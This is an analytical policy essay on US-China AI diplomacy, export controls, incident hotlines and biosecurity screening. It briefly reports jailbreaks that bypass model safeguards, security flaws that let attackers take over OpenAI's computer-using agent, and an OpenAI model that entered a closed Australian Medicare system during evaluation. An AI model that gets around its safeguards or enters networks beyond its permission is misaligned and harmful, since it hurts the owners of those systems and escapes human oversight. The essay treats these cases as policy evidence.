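The controls are supposed to preserve the American lead in AI. The time Chinese models take to match American ones on standard tests is a more direct measure of that lead than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The leading Chinese models were mostly open-weight, while the leading American ones were closed.

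A seven-month delay is consistent with such severe controls, because even a large shortage of chips can produce a fairly short delay. Suppose a Chinese developer has a quarter of its American rival's computing power, both companies' computing power grows fourfold each year, and both benefit from the threefold yearly improvement in methods that the MIRI draft assumes. The Chinese developer's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and it reaches its rival's present level after ln 4 / ln 12 = 0.56 years, or just under seven months. With only a tenth of its rival's computing power, it would need 11 months.

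The measured gap is therefore consistent with controls that work quite well, but it does not show that they caused it. Epoch's series begins after the controls did, so it has no period without them for comparison. American companies also have more money to spend, which would put them ahead anyway. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by training on the answers of American models, which chip controls do not prevent. The true gap may also be larger than the tests suggest, because American companies sometimes hold back their best models for months.

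The size of the US lead affects what Washington might accept in a treaty. A country that expects to stay seven months ahead could lose its lead during a short pause that its rival ignored, so it would need to detect cheating within a few months.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that run it. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner at home much like sending it abroad.

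Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the government's action the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and foreign access to the two models returned after about two weeks.

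The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had reportedly found one for Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*), and Anthropic understood their concern to be that the jailbroken model could help users find flaws in software. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which it thought too little to justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

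It is hard to tell who was right, because the government published no evidence. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the two sides had also quarrelled earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the government blacklisted it. In the week of the order, Anthropic had itself asked for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. It objected to how officials had used such a power, which is a fair complaint because the order came without a published standard or a detailed explanation.

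The order was also awkward for American diplomacy. Kratsios had advised other governments in February to build their AI industries on American technology, and in June their citizens suddenly lost access to the best of it. A government that followed his advice would now have good reason to keep a Chinese or European alternative ready.

### Deals with chosen partners

The United States has also negotiated several AI agreements with partners it chose. Most are political commitments or commercial deals, and they mainly concern trade.

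The American AI Exports Program began with an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. It invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and data storage to models and applications. The government helps selected groups with loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The program is meant to spread American technology before Chinese technology becomes the standard. Participants must still obey export controls.

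The Technology Prosperity Deals are non-binding memoranda that the United States signed with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. They cover AI along with fields such as quantum computing and nuclear energy. In December 2025, Washington suspended work on the British deal over unrelated trade disputes. The bargain with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia has been more concrete. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised one company in each country to buy computing power equal to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

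Pax Silica is a group of countries that want safer supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals to finished chips. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration in December 2025, and Qatar, the Emirates and India followed early in 2026. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first meeting but did not sign there. Members evidently gain only limited trust from the United States, since Singapore is now among the five countries whose companies need a licence for advanced chips.

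| Arrangement | What partners give | What the United States gives | Anything on AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Orders for American systems | Chips, models and public finance | Packages must include security measures, mainly against hackers |
| Technology Prosperity Deals | Joint research, friendly rules for AI companies | Much the same | Cooperation between government testing centres |
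| Gulf chip sales | Investment, safeguards against diversion to China | Export licences | Security of the chips, not the behaviour of models |
| Pax Silica | Coordination on minerals, factories and investment | The same, and closer ties with American industry | No duty to test models or report accidents |

None of these arrangements limits what a partner or the United States may develop, partly because few of the chosen partners train frontier models. A promise from them to hold back would achieve little, but their minerals, factories and money are very valuable.

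### Testing models with allies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, handles the safety work in the technology deals. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its new instructions include protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so CAISI now works with foreign regulators' technical advisers while helping to resist rules those advisers might recommend.

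The cooperation has still been useful. In 2025, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Combined with another weakness, they let an attacker take over the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI also belongs to a network of government institutes, including those of Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, that has run joint tests to make its members' methods comparable.

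China is not a member, but CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. In September 2025, it reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Independent confirmation would help because the centre works for China's main competitor, but anyone can download the models and repeat the test.

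Shared testing methods would be valuable under a treaty because inspectors from different countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability. At present, these methods don't give any institute the power to stop a release. Developers voluntarily let CAISI and its British counterpart test their models, and the developers decide what to do about the results.

### What about American developers?

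Export law regulates what leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. A company that trains a larger model in Texas and lets only its American staff use it has exported nothing. The Anthropic order came closest to restraining a developer, since Americans also lost access to the models, but only because Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The order did not forbid the company to train a more powerful successor.

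The administration has relied on voluntary commitments from American AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company in California may train a model on 100,000 H100s without permission, but a data centre in Malaysia now needs Washington's permission to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai.

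## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have made a few political commitments to each other on AI. They have agreed to hold talks and to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious events involving AI. Their leaders have also made statements about keeping humans in charge of weapons. None of these commitments limits what either country may develop.

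### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but did not hold a second round under Biden. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" but said the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and had argued for the UN as the main forum. The delegations issued no joint text and made no commitments.

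Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Both governments published summaries in which the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither president signed anything, and the statement included no way to check compliance.

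The promise committed the United States to little new, because its 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop" for such decisions. In May 2024, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to say the same, so getting China's commitment in writing was a modest success. The statement still allows AI a large role. A president with ten minutes to decide would formally be in control even if an AI system had interpreted the radar data, concluded that missiles were coming and recommended a response.

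### Washington, September 2026

Trump's AI diplomacy with China grew out of trade talks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment as results of his May 2026 summit with Xi in Beijing, but no AI agreement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

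Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. Afterwards, in a fact sheet quoted by The Korea Times, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. It said the two countries would hold the next exchange by November and had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry's version was nearly identical but called the forum the "China-US AI Dialogue".

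The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used only the older term. The difference could matter if the two sides ever draft rules for the channel, because Trump's officials apply the new name to all AI, while a Chinese official could reasonably read "super intelligence incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems.

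Both governments published almost the same words, so there is little doubt that they made these commitments. But they promised only to create a channel, and they set no date for opening it. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The fact sheet, released late that night, was not a signed text either. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

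A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, though he also repeated China's support for the UN, Xinhua reported.

Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often, have direct access to their presidents and have already made deals with each other. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too. The arrangement survived an early test in November, when the United States tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. China protested, but the meeting went ahead.

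### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents.

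China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. He called for broader cooperation on trade, technology and culture, and for careful management of differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). That report includes no comments from him on model testing or alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human authority over AI. Bessent's speech is therefore good evidence of what Washington wanted to discuss, but it did not commit China to anything.

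Testing is probably the most useful subject he raised. Abiri (2026), in the Chinese outlet Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, also thinks the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on similar tests, each could apply them to its own companies without admitting the other's inspectors. They would have to choose the tests carefully, because a detailed test for knowledge of biological weapons is itself a guide to that knowledge. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

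### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, but the Chinese account is much vaguer.

| Speaker | Words | What they cover | Does he report an agreement? |
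|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision | Yes |
| Bessent | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions | Yes |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The launch of major operations | Yes |
| Trump | Both leaders want AI regulations | Unspecified | Only a shared wish |
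| Xi | Both sides should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI, with no mention of the military | No, he says what the two sides should do |

Bessent's words come from The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's come from Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua. Trump made his remark to Fox News, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

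Bessent's three phrases describe different rules. If a human must take part in every military decision, the US Navy would have to change how it uses the Phalanx gun, which can find and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. If the rule covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an invasion and then let machines choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has said what counts as "major", what the human must do or how anyone would monitor compliance.

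Even a duty to confirm each strike could give humans little control. If an AI system proposes 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, one officer approving them all has a minute for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. That gives it a strong reason to avoid a slow approval process, and the American military has the same reason.

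It is unclear whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military promise, or Xi may have made the promise and preferred not to publish it. Bessent's claim is plausible, because China has said for years that humans should control weapons. But Beijing published its side of the nuclear statement in 2024, so it is evidently willing to put military commitments in writing. Its silence this time is a good reason to treat Bessent's version as unconfirmed.

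An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. But the words must be clear and the speaker must intend to commit his country, and neither is evident here. The Shenzhen understanding is at most a political commitment, and a weaker one than the nuclear statement, since only one side has described it. However, it covers much more, because armies make decisions about conventional attacks every day, while no president has decided to use nuclear weapons since 1945.

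The dialogue session promised for November may have been separate from the presidents' meeting. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, again as part of the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session.

According to The Straits Times, Chan said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve these talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". This is consistent with a country that is ahead in AI and prefers racing to mutual restraint. Such a country can still gain from preventing an accidental war, because doing so does not slow its companies.

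### What would an incident channel need?

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September it was unclear which incidents would lead either side to use the channel. EconoTimes reported that in mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. A working channel would need a definition of an incident, a threshold, named officials, a deadline and some way for the sender to show good faith.

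Defining an "incident" is difficult. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether it would mean "a stolen model? an AI-enabled intrusion? a market crash?" A company may want to hide the theft of its model, while a market crash is visible to everyone. A channel meant to prevent war is most useful when an AI system enters another country's networks without orders from any government, because the victim could easily mistake the intrusion for an attack.

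Spying complicates this. The United States and China deliberately break into each other's networks, and neither will report its own operations. If Washington reliably reported every accident, Beijing could infer that any unreported American intrusion was probably deliberate. Intelligence agencies on both sides may therefore prefer a vague definition.

If the threshold for using the line is too low, officials will send many trivial warnings, and each may reveal what a company's models can do. If it is too high, they will stay silent about events that frighten the other side. A threshold based on the kind of network entered, such as a power grid or a government database, would work better than one based on damage, which can take weeks to assess.

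Each country would need officials on duty who could acknowledge a warning without waiting for their leaders' permission. It would also need a domestic rule that makes developers report incidents quickly, because the September agreement does not require OpenAI or Alibaba to tell their own governments anything. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report incidents, but it covers only certain severe ones, and the reports go to a state office.

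Establishing good faith is the most difficult part of a hotline. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one would be a step in the right direction, but that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If Chinese officials found an American company's AI agents inside a power grid's computers, they might consider an attack and an accident equally likely. Washington would call it an accident in either case, so its message should leave their estimate of an attack at 50 per cent.

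An early warning is worth much more. Suppose Washington had called before China noticed anything. A government whose companies had caused an accident might do that 90 per cent of the time, but an attacker would be exposing its own operation and might do it only 5 per cent of the time. The probability of an attack then falls to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5 per cent.

Once the victim has found the intrusion, the sender has to offer something an attacker would not want to give away. It could disclose the addresses the agents worked from and the flaws they exploited, and announce the minute they would stop. The victim could check all of this against its own records.

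### The Medicare intrusion

The Australian case shows how such a channel might perform. On 18 June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The company reported no evidence that individual patient records were accessed, according to EconoTimes.

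Suppose the website had belonged to the Chinese government and the channel had been open.

| What the channel needs | A possible rule | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system enters a foreign network without any government's order | Covered |
| Threshold | Any government, military or critical infrastructure network | Met, although a threshold based on damage might exclude it |
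| Named officials | A duty officer in each capital who can reply at once | No help until OpenAI tells Washington |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer learns of the intrusion | A warning between one and five weeks earlier than 10 September |
| Good faith | Activity records, addresses used and flaws exploited | Possible if OpenAI kept good records |

The news took 84 days to reach Australia. OpenAI knew for 10 to 40 of those days, depending on when in August it found out, and a deadline would have removed most of that delay. But OpenAI did not know for at least the first six weeks, so even a fast hotline could not have carried a warning during that time.

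Those six weeks could have been dangerous. If Chinese officials had found the intruder in July and asked Washington about it, American officials would not have known about the operation and might honestly have denied that it was American. Beijing would have learned in September that the denial was false. American officials should instead have replied that they did not know yet and would ask American companies to search their records. The rules should therefore cover questions from the victim as well as warnings from the source, and developers would need to monitor their agents' outgoing traffic closely enough to answer those questions.

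### What the Cold War lines did

American and Soviet leaders built their hotline after messages moved dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the teleprinters and the encryption. Operators then tested the line every hour.

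The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the area, and Soviet forces nearby could check whether the aircraft behaved as he had said. An AI warning would likewise be most convincing if it described activity that the other side could then observe.

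The hotline did not oblige either side to use it, but a 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. This agreement is probably the best model for a duty to warn about AI, since it defined the event and set a threshold. But a possible nuclear explosion is much easier to define than an AI incident.

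American and Soviet warships had been colliding and aiming their guns at each other, so the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned simulated attacks and required ships to signal their intentions. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. Serious incidents became rarer, although Soviet ships broke the rules during the 1973 Middle East war. The annual meetings mostly continued even when relations were bad, perhaps because sailors on both sides wanted to stay safe.

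All three agreements were binding, but none went to the Senate for approval as a treaty. Trump could make a similar agreement with China on AI incidents by himself, though he would probably need Congress to make American developers report to the government. The naval rules were easier to follow than AI rules would be, because a captain can see a gun pointing at his ship, while investigators may need weeks to trace an AI agent.

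### Would anyone answer?

The direct lines between the United States and China have a much worse record. The two presidents have had one since 1998 and the defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, the American ambassador spent about half a day trying to reach officials who would talk to him. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused.

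China has also suspended regular talks to punish Washington. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It stopped talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to the island. China might close an AI channel in the same way during a Taiwan crisis, when each side would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

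One reason Chinese officials leave crisis calls unanswered may be that they do not dare to respond before their leaders have decided what to say. Beijing also has a strategic objection to crisis lines. It wants the American military to stop patrolling near China's coast, and Chinese officials have compared the lines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. This objection applies less to AI. American companies caused the best-known incidents of 2026, so China would often be the side receiving the warning, and it has little reason to ignore a call telling it which of its networks an American model has entered.

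The closest precedent for the AI channel is a cyber agreement that Barack Obama and Xi made in September 2015. They promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking and to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for problems with those requests. Like the September 2026 agreement, it was a political commitment that each government announced separately. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have fallen for a year or two, but by late 2018 the dialogue had lapsed and American officials were accusing China of breaking the deal.

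That history suggests that a nonbinding AI channel could help for a while, especially while both presidents want good relations. It is most likely to outlast their presidencies if it becomes routine. Operators of the 1963 hotline exchanged test messages every hour, and naval officers meeting under the 1972 agreement got to know one another by arguing about minor incidents. American and Chinese officials could start the same way, with regular tests and reports of small accidents that would cause little embarrassment.

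## Which narrow risks could be handled without a broad treaty?

Governments can use an incident channel to learn about an accident, but not to prevent one. The United States and China could also cooperate against specific dangers that both want to avoid, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, while competing on everything else. The Trump administration should find this easier to accept than a treaty, since Kratsios offered to share best practices while rejecting global governance. But some dangers that sound narrow involve the same secrets and rivalries as AI in general.

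### Four tests

A narrow agreement has a good chance of working if it passes four tests:

1. Both sides lose if the event happens.
2. Neither side has to give up an advantage it prizes.
3. Checking compliance reveals few secrets.
4. Each side gains by complying even if the other lapses.

A measure that passes the fourth test can work even if it fails the third, because each state gains by acting even if the other doesn't, so neither depends on inspecting the other. Suppose each state spends c on a measure that gives it protection worth a and the other state protection worth b. A state that acts alone gains a − c, and if both act, each gains a + b − c. With c = 1, a = 2 and b = 3, each state gains 1 by acting alone and 4 if both act. Each should act whatever the other does, and an agreement is still useful because it adds the 3 each gets from the other's action. If a were 0.5, a state that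 acted alone would lose 0.5, and each would be tempted to leave the work to the other.

| Measure | Both lose from the event | No prized advantage given up | Checking reveals few secrets | Complying pays even alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections for biological weapons | Yes | Mostly | No | Doubtful |
| Ban on using AI to make such weapons | Yes | Not if it restricts open-weight models | Not for secret state programmes | Mostly |
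| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Exchange of testing methods | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models from criminals | Yes | Yes, if spies can still try | Only if each side checks itself | Yes |
| Action against escaped agents | Yes | Not if the agent takes its model abroad | Mostly | Yes |

### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment for delivering them as weapons. Members must not help anyone else get such weapons, and must prevent people on their territory from making them. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) counts 189 member countries and notes that no independent body inspects them.

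The ban covers techniques that nobody had imagined in 1972, including AI, because it depends on the purpose of the work, but inspectors cannot see that purpose. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment that makes a medicine can also turn a pathogen into a weapon, and that some experts now think true verification is impossible. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that early negotiators even considered restricting breweries.

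A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required each country to declare its most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001 because it thought inspectors would expose secrets and still miss cheating. Fluegel describes the debate as largely stagnant since then.

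Inspections clearly fail the third test. The fourth is harder to judge. Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty banning them, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. Soviet leaders evidently saw it differently, since they secretly expanded their own programme after signing the treaty.

### Trump's AI verification system

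On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised specialists, who had watched the US avoid the subject for more than 20 years. The White House published no plan, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, written by an observer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the proposal.

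The United States submitted no working paper when the BWC's members met that December, but it held a lunchtime event. There, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and help countries write their voluntary reports on compliance. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but didn't link it to AI. The Trench reports that the American speakers sidestepped questions about how to ensure that an AI verification system worked and kept people's confidence.

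Little has followed in Geneva. A working group of BWC members is preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027, and compliance and verification is one of its seven topics, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. After the August session, the group had five negotiating days left. Its draft report had included a new body to develop verification measures, which would have been an obvious place to take an American proposal.

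The White House has fewer biosecurity specialists to draft a narrow agreement on AI and biological weapons than it did under Biden. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing a Washington Post report, says that about 30 worked there at the end of Biden's term. Trump's White House relies on a handful, and at times nobody there has worked only on biosecurity.

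The administration has done more on its own. Trump's speech blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", and in July 2026 his government banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the policy also bars some projects with countries of concern. Trump's 2025 order gave China as an example, so American scientists may find it harder to work with Chinese colleagues even on biological safety.

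Experts disagree about how much AI could help with verification, but Fluegel found none who thought it could fill the gap alone. An AI system might compare a country's purchases, publications and satellite images, and detect that a vaccine factory was buying far more growth medium than its output required. There might be an innocent reason for the purchases, and someone would still have to visit the factory to find out. Russia and China would also have to trust the system, which seems unlikely if Americans built it.

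The reasons for hope are mostly political. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant", and Fluegel thought the chance to export American AI might keep Trump interested in the convention. But that December, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day. Fluegel warned at the time that the opportunity could pass, and a year later it appears to be nearly gone.

### Would a ban on using AI add anything?

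In September 2026, Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as an example of a "narrow" agreement that every UN member could support (dpa-AFX, 2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make these weapons by any method, and Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups. A ban that only repeated these rules would be largely symbolic.

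An agreement on AI and biological weapons would be more useful if it said what governments must require of AI developers. The requirements could include testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, blocking requests for such help and reporting suspicious users. The UN Security Council could add these requirements to its 2004 resolution, which already has a committee to monitor how countries carry it out. Alternatively, members of the Biological Weapons Convention could declare in 2027 that their existing duty to prevent private weapons-making includes these requirements. Each government would then apply the rules to its own companies, which is how Kratsios says AI governance should work.

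The second test is harder to meet because China's leading models are mostly open-weight. A duty to keep dangerous biological help from the public might stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, while American companies that keep theirs closed would lose much less. Developers could instead leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data. This would give open-weight models some protection too, although an expert with the right data might be able to train the knowledge back in.

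Lewis dismisses calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". He thinks China believes it can manage the risk without a pause and might use negotiations to hamper American progress. That would be a good objection to a pause, but a ban on making biological weapons does not require one. His better argument is that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but not easier to use, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker.

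Lewis goes too far in claiming that nobody has used biological weapons apart from two small attacks. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. Fear of infection should also deter a government more than a cult that wants mass death. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed in its biological attacks. This supports Lewis's point that such attacks are difficult, but the cult failed partly because it lacked skill, which AI might supply.

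### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone has to make a pathogen's genetic material before a digital sequence can infect anyone, and most researchers order synthetic DNA from specialised companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes the step from digital sequence to physical material as the main point at which to stop misuse. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

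The US government's first guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders, issued in 2010, was voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a much stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. New laboratory machines that make DNA must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

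The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The biologist Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the agency in charge would get enough money, according to 王方's (2026) *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on a *Science* article. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University added that the policy leaves out machines already in use and applies only in the United States.

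Other governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds, as the comparison by Mehta and Hopkins shows.

| Place | Rule on screening | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers | Loss of funding |
| European Union | Proposed duty on everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA | Fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, if adopted |
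| New Zealand | Proposed duty on suppliers | None yet, because the bill has stalled |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| China | No national rule, but large suppliers such as BGI say they follow an industry standard | Voluntary |

Screening easily passes the first two tests, since no government values letting strangers buy dangerous DNA. It also passes the third, because researchers were able to check 38 suppliers without entering a laboratory, by placing orders on behalf of a fictitious organisation. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of the 38 shipped material they should have questioned, including 12 of the 13 that belong to the industry's own screening group. A screening requirement is therefore worth little unless somebody tests how well companies screen, and the new American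 policy at least provides for such testing.

The fourth test is the weak point, because a buyer turned away in one country can try another. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it. Gammack, an industry executive, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a company may win an order by skipping the checks. National screening still stops some attackers, but each country's rules work better when other countries adopt them too.

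Governments could require screening of synthetic DNA orders without a treaty or a new organisation. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, and governments could write it into their own laws. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could affect about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep those customers. That estimate is plausible only for a law that covers every American buyer, which two bills in Congress would bring closer. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI support mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is welcome but required little sacrifice from them, since the duty would fall on DNA companies.

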